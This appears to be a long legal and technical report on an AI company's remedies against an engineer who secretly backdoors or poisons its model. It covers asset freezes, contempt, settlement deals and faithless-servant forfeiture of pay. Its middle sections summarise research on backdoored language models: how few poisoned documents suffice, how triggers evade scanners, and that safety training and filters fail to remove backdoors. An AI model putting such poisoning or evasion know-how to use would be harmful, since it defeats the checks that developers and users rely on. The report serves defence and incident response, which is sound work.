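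The rule doesn't apply to a plaintiff who claims a particular asset as its own. If the company can trace the sponsor's $3 million to an account and claim that money, rather than damages of the same amount, a judge may freeze the account. This exception doesn't cover the engineer's $4 million of savings, which came from honest pay and other sources.

Federal Rule 64 lets a plaintiff use the local state's procedures for securing property before judgment. The usual one is attachment, in which a court has an officer take or tie up the property. California allows it only for contract claims of a fixed or easily calculated amount. Against an individual, the claim must also arise from that person's trade, business or profession, and an engineer will argue that an employee doesn't conduct one. A claim for the $1.75 million of vested stock, which a clawback clause would make repayable, fits these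 limits much better than a claim for the $60 million retraining bill. A company that pleads only disloyalty, which is a tort, can't get an attachment against a California resident.

New York allows attachment before judgment on any claim for money, but the plaintiff must show a particular ground, such as that the defendant lives outside the state or is hiding or moving property to defeat a judgment. The plaintiff must also prove that it will probably win. An engineer who lives in San Francisco and has a brokerage account in New York is therefore more exposed to attachment there than one who lives in Brooklyn.

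Both states require the plaintiff to post security and to pay for a wrongful attachment. A large AI company should be able to afford that, but its lawyer would hesitate to seek an attachment if the evidence against the engineer came from a shared login.

Employers in England and China can get a defendant's assets frozen before judgment more easily than US employers can. English courts have granted freezing orders since the *Mareva* case of 1975, and can extend them to assets worldwide if the claimant has a good arguable case and there is a real risk that the defendant will move the money. In China, the court must decide an urgent application within 48 hours, and an applicant that hasn't yet sued has 30 days to do so.

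### How long it takes

| Case or measure | Period | Time |
|---|---|---|
| xAI v. Li | Discovery of the copying to the suit | 17 days |
| xAI v. Li | Suit to TRO | 5 days |
| xAI v. Li | Suit to the rescheduled hearing on a preliminary injunction | About 3 months |
| xAI v. OpenAI | Suit to final dismissal | About 9 months |
| Morgan Stanley v. Skowron | Suit in 2012 to judgment in December 2013 | A little over a year |
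| ByteDance v. Tian | Acceptance of the case to the first judgment | Up to 22 months, with an appeal pending |
| Guild's arbitration against its three employees | 2021 to 2023 | About 2 years |
| Federal civil cases that reach trial | Filing to trial, median in recent years | About 3 years |

Skowron's case was quick because he had already pleaded guilty to a crime, so Morgan Stanley didn't have to prove what he did. Few employers can count on a guilty plea. The median federal civil case takes less than a year, but that is because most settle or are dismissed. A judgment doesn't always end the dispute, either. In May 2026, the court was still deciding whether Guild's complaint against CrossCountry, over the same events as its arbitration, was valid.

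Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, five months later. The emergency order in Li's case took a small fraction of that time, but every money judgment in the table took longer. At the same pace, a company that sued over a tampered model would release about seven more before a federal trial, which would then concern a model that nobody uses. The claim for money can still be worthwhile, but the company would have to find and fix the problem without waiting for the court. Retiring the model doesn't necessarily end the danger either, because companies often train new models on data or outputs from old ones.

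The company's claims can also expire. It has three years to sue under the DTSA, counted from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have. California's computer law also allows three years, from the act or from the discovery of the damage, whichever is later. For contract claims, New York gives six years from the breach, whether or not the employer knew about it. California gives four years for a written contract, and its courts sometimes start the period later when the breach was secret. If a backdoor stays hidden long enough, the contract claim against the person who planted it could expire before the company finds it, unless the contract also made each month of silence a new breach.

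## Removing the hidden change from the model

While a lawsuit is pending, the company still has a model with a hidden change in it. Only its other engineers can find the change, undo it and withdraw the altered model from customers. The court helps them mostly by ordering the engineer who made the change to disclose what it was.

### What a judge can order the engineer to do

The simplest orders a judge can make require the engineer to stay off company systems, return laptops and access keys, and hand over any copies of the weights or the poisoned data.

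An order requiring the engineer to answer questions is more useful. In a federal case, the two sides normally have to meet and plan the case before either can question the other, but a judge can allow questions earlier. Judge Lin did this when she gave Li seven days to answer xAI's questions under oath. The company should ask what input triggers the behavior, what the model then does, when and through which files the engineer made the change, whether there are other changes, and who else knows the trigger.

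A judge would almost certainly refuse to order the engineer to repair the model. American courts don't force people to work for an employer, partly because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude and partly because a judge can't tell whether reluctant work is any good. Section 3390 of California's Civil Code rules out such orders for personal services, and a British statute of 1992 does the same for employees. The company loses little by this, because it would probably not want the engineer editing its weights again. But the rule also limits how much help it can get from the engineer. It can take a deposition, but a federal deposition normally lasts one day of seven hours, which is not long to explain how somebody poisoned a dataset over several months.

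### When the engineer won't answer

A judge can hold someone who disobeys a court order in contempt, and fine or jail them until they comply. In a well-known recent case, investigators looking for child abuse images had a warrant for the encrypted hard drives of a man named Rawls, who said he couldn't remember the passwords. He went to jail for contempt in September 2015 and stayed there for more than four years. A federal appeals court then ordered his release because a statute limits such confinement to 18 months, according to Justia's *United States v. Apple Mac Pro Computer* (2020). The statute covers a witness who refuses to "testify or provide other information" (quoted in Techdirt's *Appeals Court Rules That People Can't Be Locked Up Indefinitely*), so the limit would probably also apply to an engineer who refused to name a trigger in a federal case.

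Forgetting the trigger is a weak excuse for an engineer held in contempt for not disclosing it. The person in contempt must show that obeying is impossible, according to a Supreme Court decision listed among the precedents in Midpage's *United States v. Apple Macpro Computer* (2017), which summarizes an earlier ruling in Rawls's case. The engineer might meet that burden if the trigger was a random string typed once, 14 months earlier.

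The right to silence is the larger obstacle, because it can prevent contempt altogether while a prosecution is possible. The judge who ordered Rawls to unlock his drives reasoned that decrypting them was not testimony. Another federal appeals court had reached the opposite result in 2012, so even that point is disputable. Naming a trigger is much more clearly testimony, because the engineer reveals what they know and comes close to admitting that they planted it. A prosecutor can remove the obstacle by asking a court to compel the answer under immunity, which bars the government from using the answer against the engineer. The company can ask the prosecutor to do this but cannot require it, and prosecutors often hesitate because immunity complicates their case.

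An engineer who stays silent without a valid privilege can lose the lawsuit. Google sued two men whom it accused of running a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. They handed over almost no evidence, and Judge Cote (2022) entered judgment against them as a sanction. An AI company could win its claim for money this way but still not know what triggers the hidden change.

San Francisco had a similar problem in 2008, when it suspended Terry Childs, a network engineer who alone held the passwords to the city's network. The city was shut out for 12 days, according to ABA Journal's *Password-hoarding computer engineer was properly convicted, appeals court says*. Fay reported for The Register that the first password Childs gave investigators was fake. Oates reported for the same site that the mayor visited Childs in jail, where he was held on $5 million bail, and persuaded him to hand over the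 working passwords. The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Childs* (2013) records a sentence of four years in prison and more than $1.4 million in restitution.

The city got its answer quickly because Childs was already in jail on criminal charges, a pressure no civil litigant can apply. Getting the passwords didn't end the city's expense. Officials said they had spent about $900,000 on consultants to review his work, according to eWeek. A company that learned the trigger for a hidden change would also worry about what else the engineer had done.

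### Giving up claims for a full account

A company that can't force someone to disclose what he did can offer him something in return for disclosing it. In March 2025 Rippling, a US maker of HR software, sued Keith O'Brien, a payroll manager for the company in Dublin, alleging that he had passed its secrets to a rival, Deel. The High Court ordered him to preserve his phone, but he destroyed it with an axe. The Irish Times (2025) reported that he faced possible jail for contempt. He said that after a hearing on March 19 he felt Deel's support was "beginning to pull away", and he agreed to cooperate. *Former Irish Rippling employee says he passed information to rival firm* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that he turned over devices, sat for interviews and swore a statement confessing to spying for money. The court had heard the statement by April 2. Rippling settled with him, and the judge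 saw no purpose in punishing him. Deel denies wrongdoing.

No money judgment in the cases covered so far came nearly that fast, but the price was high. According to Deel, as reported in CTech's *Newly unsealed documents tie Deel to payments for alleged Rippling spy*, Rippling paid O'Brien €110,700, covered his expenses and legal risk in the US, and gave him back 820 unvested stock units. Deel argues that this makes him a bought witness. *Deel loses bid to bar key witness in Rippling spy case* (Stan, 2026) reports that he later declined to answer more than 100 of Deel's questions and requests, partly on Fifth Amendment grounds. The US judge still refused in September 2026 to exclude his testimony, noting that Deel had turned down an assurance that O'Brien would not rely on the privilege.

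An employer should be wary of paying an engineer to reveal a hidden change. After an Indiana college laid off a system administrator named Williams, it found that it had lost control of its Google account, and 2,000 students were locked out. Campus Technology's *College Lays Off Sys Admin and Loses Access to Google* (2017) reports that his lawyer asked for $200,000 and a clean reference in return for his help. The college sued, and the court ordered Williams to pay $248,350. Giving up claims against the engineer is safer than paying, because the engineer gains nothing they didn't already have.

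Once the invented company has dismissed the engineer, it keeps the $3 million of unvested stock whatever happens. The most it could still collect, before legal fees, is $7 million, made up of the engineer's $4 million of savings and the sponsor's $3 million. Retraining costs $60 million, so giving up the whole $7 million in exchange for the engineer's account is worthwhile if the account raises the chance of avoiding a full retraining by at least about 12 percentage points. If the engineer hands over the sponsor's money as part of the deal, the company gives up only the savings, and the figure falls to about 7 points. These figures leave out the effect on other engineers, who may conclude that they can bargain their way out of tampering.

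Several terms need care:

- The company can't promise that nobody will prosecute. It also must not take money for keeping quiet about a crime, which is itself a crime in California. The engineer's lawyer will want prosecutors to agree in writing not to use the account, so the deal may need three parties.
- The release should cover only the engineer and leave the claims against the sponsor alone.
- The release should lapse if the account turns out to be false or incomplete. The filings in the Rippling case show a €150,000 penalty if O'Brien disparages the company. An AI company would do better to attach the money to leaving something out.

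The company can quickly check much of what the engineer says. It can try the trigger on the altered model, where a false trigger will plainly fail, as Childs's first password did. It can also try the trigger on versions saved before the date the engineer gave. It can train one small model with the files the engineer named and another without them, to see whether only the first picks up the behavior. Bank records are another check. Fortune (2025) reported that O'Brien had sworn he received $6,000 in November 2024, and unsealed records later showed $6,000 leaving a Deel account and reaching him through the account of an executive's wife.

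None of this shows that the engineer's account is complete. An engineer who planted two backdoors and confesses to only one will pass every test, which is the best reason to keep the release conditional for several years.

### Finding the trigger without the engineer

If the engineer stays silent, the company has to search for the change itself. It may know from an incident what the model does but not what triggers the behavior. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied almost exactly this situation, looking for triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", rather than by an arbitrary string. Their methods recovered the triggers in models with simple planted backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

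Microsoft's researchers have the most encouraging results. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behavior. It relies on the tendency of models to memorize the poisoned examples used to train them. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come just before a user's message, and lets it continue 510 times under different settings. A poisoned model often repeats whole training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects the phrases that recur and ranks them by three signs:

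- the model attends to the phrase almost separately from the rest of the prompt;
- its answers become much less varied;
- its answers differ sharply from those it gives without the phrase.

The detection method found 36 of 41 backdoors (88 percent) that make a model produce a fixed output, and five of six that make it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Those models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than a leading company's main model has. The scanner looks for fixed triggers, and the paper acknowledges that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase. Microsoft's blog post announcing the work adds that the scanner needs the model's files, which a company examining its own model would have. The post recommends using the scanner as one defense among several.

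The scanner also depends on the model memorizing the poisoned data, which doesn't always happen. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak signs of memorization. Their alternative trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Because those prompts don't include the trigger, the imitator never learns the hidden behavior, so the two models diverge on the trigger and on prompts close to it in meaning. On eight planted backdoors, the method scored between 0.30 and 0.80 for ranking the revealing prompts in its top ten, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores about 0.01 to 0.02. However, they had deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers in the test set, and a company that doesn't know the trigger might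 have none.

The other recent results are mixed:

- *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks at how training changed the weights. On the small model used to develop the method, backdoored versions scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the alarm threshold, but on a Qwen model only 1.34 to 4.52 times, with a threshold that rests on a single clean model. An early version also flagged two of six clean models, until a correction removed the false alarms.
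- *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests models only through their answers, feeding each one back in as the next prompt. This turned up a trigger in 2.16 percent of attempts, and in one of the six models it found nothing.
- *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark for the ICML conference, found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably brings out the backdoor. The search tends to turn up ordinary ways of getting round a model's safety rules instead.

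In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street held a contest using something closer to a commercial model. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, reports that the firm planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, apparently using about 20,000 GPU hours, and gave contestants the weights. Three people found the trigger for one of the models and nobody fully identified the other two, according to Jane Street's results as relayed by tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Unlike the invented company's security team before the discovery, the contestants knew that a backdoor was there.

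### Dating the change and going back

The first step in the repair is to find when the tampering began, because everything trained after that is suspect. This is fairly easy if the company knows the trigger. It runs the trigger on each saved version of the model, starting with the oldest, and notes the first one that responds. The version just before it may already have begun to learn the association from the same bad data, so it's prudent to go back further.

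Without the trigger, the company depends on records. Banerjee and Aarne explain that random damage to the weights shows up as a sudden jump in the model's error rate, which developers log with each saved version. They also recommend signing saved versions, so that nobody can swap in an altered model unnoticed. These records won't reveal poisoned data, because it leaves the error rate looking normal. In the invented example, the change is 14 months old, and the access logs from that time are gone because they are kept for only 90 days.

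The next step is to restore a version saved before the tampering. This can fail because a team deleted the old versions to save space, or because the company got the date of the tampering wrong and the restored version already contains the change. The company also loses every improvement made since that version. With about five months between releases, a 14-month-old model is nearly three releases behind.

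How much retraining the company needs depends largely on which stage of training the engineer altered. If the bad examples went into post-training, the base model is probably sound, and the company can repeat the later stage for much less than $60 million. If they went into the original training data, it has to start again. The company could learn which stage was affected in an afternoon if the engineer explained what they did.

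### Cleaning the data and retraining

The company then has to remove the bad data, or the new model will learn the same thing. That data may be hard to find because there may be so little of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to compromise models of every size they tested, although the largest had over 20 times as much clean training data as the smallest. With a larger model, the company therefore has to find about the same number of documents in a much larger dataset. A partial clean-up may achieve nothing. If an engineer had planted 2,500 documents and the company removed 90 percent of them, 250 would remain.

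Filters can't be relied on to remove poisoned training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment, Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned samples even though it had been told exactly how the poisoning worked and what behavior it produced. If nobody can separate the poisoned samples from the clean ones, the safe course is to discard every dataset the engineer had write access to. For a senior engineer on the main model, that could be most of the post-training data.

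Before paying for retraining, the company will want to know whether it can fix the model it has. Ordinary safety training is unlikely to work. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2024 that it failed to remove planted backdoors and, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note, that training a model on hostile prompts made the backdoors harder to detect. More specialized methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of the field, reports that one method, which trains the model to resist disturbances to its internal activity, improved removal in the models tested without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

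Knowing the trigger makes another method possible. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computing institute, planted triggers that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. They then found internal features that could be used to distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Switching off some of these features suppressed the behavior, though many others had no control over it. This is a strong reason to bargain for the trigger. However, a language switch is a harmless test case, and nobody has shown that the method works on a large commercial model.

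Retraining from a clean version with clean data is the most dependable repair, but it can still fail if the engineer left another way into the pipeline or if a colleague who helped is still employed. The company should have people who never worked with the engineer run the new training, or at least check it.

### Testing the replacement

The new model is easier to test if the company knows the trigger, but testing only that phrase isn't enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off the harmful behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of the trigger could too, and in their smallest model single pieces worked about half the time. The company should therefore also test variants and fragments, first on the old model to learn which ones work, and then on the new one.

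Passing a test shows only that the model doesn't respond to the inputs tested. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that some audits have missed hidden loyalties. If a customer asks whether the model is clean, an honest company can describe what it replaced and what it tested, but should not guarantee the result. It should also check who wrote its tests, since the engineer who altered the model, if senior, may have helped write them.

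### Copies the company no longer controls

Retraining takes months, and the company has to decide what customers use meanwhile. The cautious choice is to switch to the last release before the tampering. If that is impractical, the company can put a filter in front of the altered model. *LoRAScan* (2026), a filter for models altered through small add-on modules, rejected 98.49 percent of 12,475 triggered prompts and let through 96.59 percent of 12,475 ordinary ones. It therefore missed about 190 triggered prompts and rejected roughly 425 ordinary ones. A sponsor who can try repeatedly needs only one triggered prompt to get through, so a filter is a stopgap for weeks and does not repair the model.

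A company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it in minutes. Copies on customers' machines are harder to replace, because the company needs a contractual right to make customers replace them and a way to check that they have done so. If the company has published the weights, it can't get them back. A judge can order the engineer to delete a copy, but strangers who downloaded the model under an open license have done nothing wrong, and many will have built their own versions on it. All the company can do is publish a warning. If the warning includes the trigger, users can test their copies, but other people can use the trigger to exploit them.

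The altered model's output may need recalling too. In the scenario that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, nine months pass before anyone notices the security holes in the coding model's output. Nobody can then tell the safe code from the rest, so companies have to rewrite software that may be fine.

The hidden change can also pass to successor models inside the company, because developers often train new models on the answers of older ones. Screening those answers may not help. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that one model can pass a trait to another through data with no visible connection to that trait, as long as both started from the same base model. Over 14 months, the invented company has probably trained at least one successor this way, and it should run every test on that model as well. If the successor responds to the trigger, replacing both models could double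 the $60 million cost.

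## Taking back pay under the faithless-servant doctrine

A company's simplest money claim against a disloyal engineer is usually for the engineer's pay. Payroll records show the amount, and in several states the company doesn't have to prove a loss. New York has the strictest rule, the faithless-servant doctrine, under which a disloyal employee forfeits the pay earned during the disloyalty, even if the work was good.

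The law professor Charles Sullivan, quoted in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Bruce Kaye v. Alan P. Rosefielde* (2015), observed that judges tend to call this remedy "forfeiture" when the employer hasn't paid yet and "disgorgement" when it wants its money back, but that the principle is the same. An AI company will nearly always want disgorgement, because it pays its engineers every month and learns of the tampering later.

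### How New York built the rule

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, wrote in *Turner v. Konwenhoven* (1885) that a disloyal employee loses promised pay only if the misconduct "substantially violates the contract of service". The remark wasn't necessary to the decision, so it didn't bind later judges.

The next year the same court decided *Murray v. Beard*. A timber broker had sued for commissions on a sale he arranged while he had competing obligations to different dealers. The court denied the commissions, writing that an agent forfeits any right to pay if he acts against the principal in any part of a transaction, or hides an interest that would naturally influence him.

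In *Lamdin v. Broadway Surface Advertising* (1936), an employee had advanced his own interests by getting due bills, a kind of IOU, instead of cash, and the court held that he couldn't collect the rest of his salary. It added that a disloyal employee must also hand over secret profits, so an employer can claim a sponsor's payment as well as the salary.

In *Murray* and *Lamdin* the employer still held the money, but an AI company would already have paid the engineer. *Wechsler v. Bowman* (1941) allows a principal to recover commissions it has already paid to an unfaithful agent.

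The sentence that judges quote most often comes from *Feiger v. Iral Jewelry* (1977), where the Court of Appeals wrote that it makes no difference if the employee's services benefited the employer or if the employer can't prove any damage. The employee won that case because the court found no disloyalty.

These cases left New York with two standards. Under *Turner*, the disloyalty must substantially violate the contract or, in the words of a lower court in 1917, permeate the employee's service "in its most material and substantial part". Under *Murray* and *Lamdin*, any breach of the duty of loyalty is enough. The courts have never reconciled the two or explained when each applies, and judges usually avoid choosing by finding that the conduct meets both. The choice would matter for an engineer who once corrupted a colleague's data out of spite, took no money and otherwise worked hard. That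 engineer has breached the duty of loyalty, but can fairly argue that the breach didn't permeate the job.

### Phansalkar and the first disloyal act

The leading modern decision is *Phansalkar v. Andersen Weinroth & Co* (2003), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Rohit Phansalkar was an investment banker at Andersen Weinroth, a small firm that placed its people on the boards of companies it did business with. Under the firm's policy, anything they received from those companies as directors belonged to the firm, and this was its only dependable income from year to year. Phansalkar failed to report 40,000 options and 600 shares from one company, and 35,000 options and $3,000 in fees from another. He also did not disclose two board seats, one of which a company had offered to the firm.

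The trial judge found that Phansalkar had been disloyal, but thought the misdeeds were isolated and ordered him to forfeit only the pay tied to the deals in which they occurred. He therefore kept a judgment of $4.4 million for shares in a fuel-technology company, which the firm's two owners had sold him cheaply to persuade him to stay and had later taken back. The Second Circuit reversed, holding that he had forfeited everything the firm had awarded him since October 15, 1999, the day he first received options without reporting them. He lost the shares and also had to return two and a half months of salary, about $52,000.

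Phansalkar argued that he had merely failed to disclose things and that the trial judge had found no intent to defraud. The appeals court replied that New York law requires no such intent, and that it was enough that he knew what he was keeping from the firm. An engineer who hid a behavior in a model as a private experiment, with no plan to harm anyone, could expect the same answer.

The court also set narrow limits on apportionment, which would let an employee keep the pay for honest work done during the same period. It is available only if

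- the parties agreed on pay for each task, such as a commission on each sale;
- the employee did nothing wrong on some of the tasks; and
- the disloyalty on the other tasks neither tainted the honest ones nor interfered with them.

An earlier case, *Sequa v. GBJ* (1998), met these conditions. A consultant earned a separate fee on each of more than forty leasing deals and misstated an expense of $29,000 on one of them. He lost the whole $900,000 fee for that deal but kept his other fees.

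A salaried engineer fails the first condition, so a New York judge following *Phansalkar* won't consider how many hours the engineer spent tampering. A contractor might meet it. Suppose a contractor earns $20,000 for each of 50 training datasets and poisons one. If the company used the other 49 in separate models, the contractor loses only the $20,000 paid for the poisoned dataset. If the company trained a single model on all 50, it can argue that the poisoned dataset spoiled the rest and that the contractor should forfeit the full $1 million.

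In *Phansalkar*, a federal court predicted how New York's courts would rule. It called its task-by-task exception "tenuous" because no New York state court had yet accepted it. One did in *G.K. Alan v. Lazzari* (2007), and the Court of Appeals affirmed that decision in 2008. New York's courts have not extended the exception to salaried employees.

### Morgan Stanley's $31 million

Morgan Stanley paid the hedge-fund manager Joseph Skowron $31,067,356.76 between April 2007 and December 2010. He later pleaded guilty to conspiring to trade on inside information during almost all of that time. In *Morgan Stanley v. Skowron* (S.D.N.Y. 2013), Judge Shira Scheindlin ruled that he had to forfeit the entire sum, less the restitution he owed in his criminal case. The restitution was 20 percent of his pay, or about $6.2 million, which left almost $25 million to forfeit. The Second Circuit had earlier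 rejected Scheindlin's more lenient approach to forfeiture in *Phansalkar*.

Skowron conceded that he had been disloyal but argued that the disloyalty didn't permeate his work, since he had admitted to only one instance of insider trading. Scheindlin rejected this, relying heavily on Morgan Stanley's Code of Conduct, which Skowron's offer letter required him to follow. The Code banned insider trading in bold italics and required employees to report their own possible violations promptly. Skowron had concealed his part for years and had lied to the Securities and Exchange Commission under oath. Because he had a written duty to report himself, his disloyalty continued for several years after the trade.

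An AI company could use the same reasoning against an engineer who changed one file on one afternoon, provided the engineer had signed a promise to report any breach.

The choice-of-law clause also helped the employer. Skowron lived in Connecticut and said he did most of his work there, and the clause provided only that New York law governed "this Agreement". His lawyers argued that this wording covered claims for breach of contract but not for disloyalty. Scheindlin applied New York law because the Second Circuit had held earlier in 2013, in *Carco v. Maconachy*, that a faithless-servant claim is in essence a contract claim. The same reasoning had let the employer in *Carco* recover its legal fees for a faithless-servant claim under a clause about breach of the agreement. A company with similarly narrow wording can cite both decisions, though they won't help much against an engineer who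 works in California.

Skowron also had to forfeit his bonuses. Most of his pay came from fees based on the size and performance of the funds he managed. He asked the judge to treat these fees as commissions, but the bank calculated them by the month or year rather than by the trade, and two other managers shared the decisions. An engineer would probably also forfeit an annual bonus for a successful model, since it rewards a team's work over a period.

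### People on ordinary salaries

The doctrine also applies to people who earn far less. John Whalen, who ran the parks and recreation department of Binghamton, New York, admitted to stealing more than $50,000 from the city between January 2007 and November 2012. The trial judge thought that his otherwise "unblemished" 35 years of service might reduce what he owed. In *City of Binghamton v Whalen* (2016), the Appellate Division, Third Department, a mid-level state appeals court, disagreed. It ordered him to repay everything he had earned during the period of the thefts, $316,535.54, and relieved the city of providing the health insurance he had earned through his job.

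Another department of the same court had ordered an equally broad forfeiture in 2009, in a case brought by the William Floyd school district on Long Island. The trial judge had limited the loss of insurance benefits to ten years. The appeals court made it permanent because repeatedly disloyal employees also forfeit deferred compensation, according to the opinion on Midpage, a legal database.

Arbitrators apply the doctrine as well. In 2018 a New York appeals court upheld an arbitrator's order that a legal recruiter named Mahn return pay, after the arbitrator found that she had secretly shared her firm's confidential information with competitors. Courts rarely overturn an arbitrator for misreading the law, so a company that arbitrates is usually bound by the arbitrator's version of the doctrine, even if it favors the employee. Public Personnel Law (2014) describes a dispute in which a school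 district and a teachers' union asked an arbitrator whether a former employee should lose her retiree health insurance under the doctrine, and the arbitrator found that it didn't apply.

### Employees who kept their pay

New York courts have refused forfeiture under the *Turner* standard mainly when the employee committed a single disloyal act or when the employer knew about the conduct and put up with it. In *Schwartz v. Leonard* (1988), a lawyer took files he had been working on from his employer's office and set up his own practice. The court saw no persistent pattern of disloyalty and did not make him forfeit any pay. In *Bravin v. Fashion Week* (1973), the employer had accused someone of insubordination, threats and obscene writings but kept that person on, so it could not withhold the pay.

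Other employees have at least delayed or reduced the loss of their pay. An employee of Bon Temps, a job-placement agency, secretly took commissions on two occasions. In 1995 an appeals court held that the agency could recover every later commission only if it showed that the two occasions weren't isolated, or that the employee had gone beyond preparing a rival business and actually competed. In 1989 a federal judge let a purchasing agent for fur breeders keep the commissions on 20,000 furs that he had bought honestly. In 2006 the Second Circuit apportioned the pay of a sales representative who earned part of it through commissions on individual sales.

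None of these people wrecked the employer's product, but their cases suggest what an engineer's lawyer would argue. The best argument is that planting a backdoor is a single act. It is weak if a sponsor paid the engineer, because the hidden payment is the kind of interest that *Murray* requires an agent to disclose, and weaker still if the engineer also misled colleagues. It is much stronger if the engineer halted one training run in anger and admitted it the following week. The Beijing dispute over Tian Keyu falls in between. A New York judge hearing it would first have to decide how long the interference lasted, because Tian and his former colleagues disagree about that.

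Under the cases on tolerated conduct, a company that keeps a suspected engineer at work for months to try to identify the sponsor risks appearing to accept the conduct. A few weeks of investigation is unlikely to look like acceptance. To be safe, the company can record in writing, when it opens the investigation, that it doesn't accept the conduct and will claim the pay.

### New Jersey and the Restatement

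New Jersey judges have much more discretion over taking back pay than New York judges. Alan Rosefielde was chief operating officer, and in effect general counsel, of several timeshare companies that paid him $500,000 a year. The trial judge found that he had secretly enlarged his own stakes in the business, arranged for the forging of deeds and lied to a health insurer. The judge could hardly imagine worse conduct by a corporate officer, but refused to take back any salary because the companies hadn't shown that his disloyalty cost them anything.

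The New Jersey Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It held that an employer can recover a disloyal employee's pay without proving a loss, because pay for a disloyal period is in effect unearned. The trial judge has discretion over whether to order repayment, and should consider the employee's level of responsibility and pay, the number of disloyal acts, how far they endangered the business, and how much planning went into them. Any order should cover only the pay periods in which the employee was disloyal.

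Most of these factors count against the hypothetical engineer, who earns $1.8 million a year, endangered the company's main product and planned the change with an outsider. Only the number of acts is in the engineer's favor. The argument in a New Jersey court would therefore be mostly about whether a month in which the engineer only kept quiet counts as a disloyal pay period. If it does, the engineer may lose their entire salary. The National Law Review points to a footnote in the opinion that lets a judge take all the pay of someone who was disloyal in every pay period.

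The Restatement (Third) of Agency also favors discretion. Under its commentary, the employer need not prove damage, and the judge considers the particular work and breach to decide whether the disloyalty tainted everything the agent did or only separately paid transactions. This approach favors employees more than *Phansalkar* does, though an employee who subverts the product they work on every day has tainted most of their work.

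English courts are more protective of salaries. In *Item Software v Fassihi* (2004), a director had secretly tried to undermine his company's negotiations with a supplier so that he could take the contract himself. The Court of Appeal still held that he could claim the salary that had built up daily in the month of his dismissal. The Beijing court that ordered Tian to forfeit his wages reached a result closer to New York's approach, whatever its reasoning.

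### California

California has no rule called the faithless-servant doctrine, and under the state's wage laws the company has to win in court before it can take back pay. But there is legal authority for making a disloyal employee give up a salary, and the company's lawyers would have to base their claim on it.

In *J.C. Peacock v. Hasko* (1961), the oldest useful case, the Court of Appeal held that someone who violates the duty of loyalty can't recover pay even for services already performed. The New Jersey Supreme Court counts it among the decisions from about ten states that allow forfeiture without proof of loss. Like *Murray*, though, *Peacock* concerns money the employer hasn't yet paid.

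In the Ninth Circuit's *Purolator Prods., Inc. v. Torite Indus., Inc.* (1969), the employer recovered salaries. Several Purolator employees, including the sales manager, had set up a company, Torite. From 1962 to 1964, they steered a contract to a third party and secretly did the work themselves in their own time. The trial judge took the profits from this scheme but let them keep their salaries. Later, Torite secretly bid against Purolator for contracts to make filter parts. For that period, the judge ordered two of the employees to repay about seven months' salary, $10,754.49 in total, and added punitive damages. A New York court applying *Phansalkar* could have taken their pay from 1962 onward.

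*Purolator* is weaker authority than its result suggests. The employer appealed because it wanted more money, and it didn't supply a trial transcript. The appeals court affirmed in a few lines and didn't have to decide whether the employees could have resisted the salary award.

The employees did contest the claim in the California Court of Appeal's *Service Employees International Union, Local 250 v. Colcord* (2008). Two field representatives of a union, while still on its payroll, had secretly organized a campaign to remove it as the bargaining agent for emergency medical technicians. The trial judge included Colcord's salary and benefits for that period in the union's damages, and both representatives appealed. The court's opinion cites *Peacock* and *Purolator* as authority, so an employer can point to a modern state opinion that treats the older cases as good law.

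The engineer's lawyer would still raise section 221 of the Labor Code, the ban on collecting wages already paid. The best answer is the California Court of Appeal's *Finnegan v. Schrader* (2001). Carl Schrader accepted a job managing a local sanitary district, at $7,500 a month, before he resigned from its board. That broke a conflict-of-interest law and made his contract void, and he had to repay all $70,812 he had received. He argued that section 221 protected his wages. The court replied that the legislature passed the section to stop employers from using secret deductions and kickbacks to underpay their staff. In a passage reproduced by Alexi, a legal research service, it added that the wage laws don't shield a public official from liability for a conflict of interest.

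The company can argue by analogy to Schrader's case that a judge's order isn't a secret deduction and that the wage laws don't protect a saboteur. But Schrader's contract was void from the start because a statute prohibited it, while the engineer's is valid. In published decisions, no California court appears to have ordered a private employee to give up more than a year of pay over the objection that section 221 forbids it.

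An employer in San Francisco should therefore claim the salary as damages for the tort of disloyalty, as in *Purolator* and *Colcord*, arguing that it paid for loyal service and didn't get it. It should limit the claim to the months in which it can prove disloyal conduct. The engineer will probably reply that the company also got 14 months of real engineering work. Under *Feiger*, that work is irrelevant in New York, but a California judge could well take it into account. A lab with offices in both states could recover very different sums from two engineers who did the same thing.

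### Does vested stock count as pay?

The hypothetical engineer receives five-sixths of their pay in shares, so the value of the claim depends mostly on how a court treats stock. The Second Circuit counted Phansalkar's cheap shares as pay because the firm had offered them to reward and keep him, even though he had put $60,000 of his own money into them. Stock units are an easier case because employees give only work in exchange for them. Options are slightly less certain because a New York appeals court raised but did not decide in 1994 whether disloyalty forfeits them.

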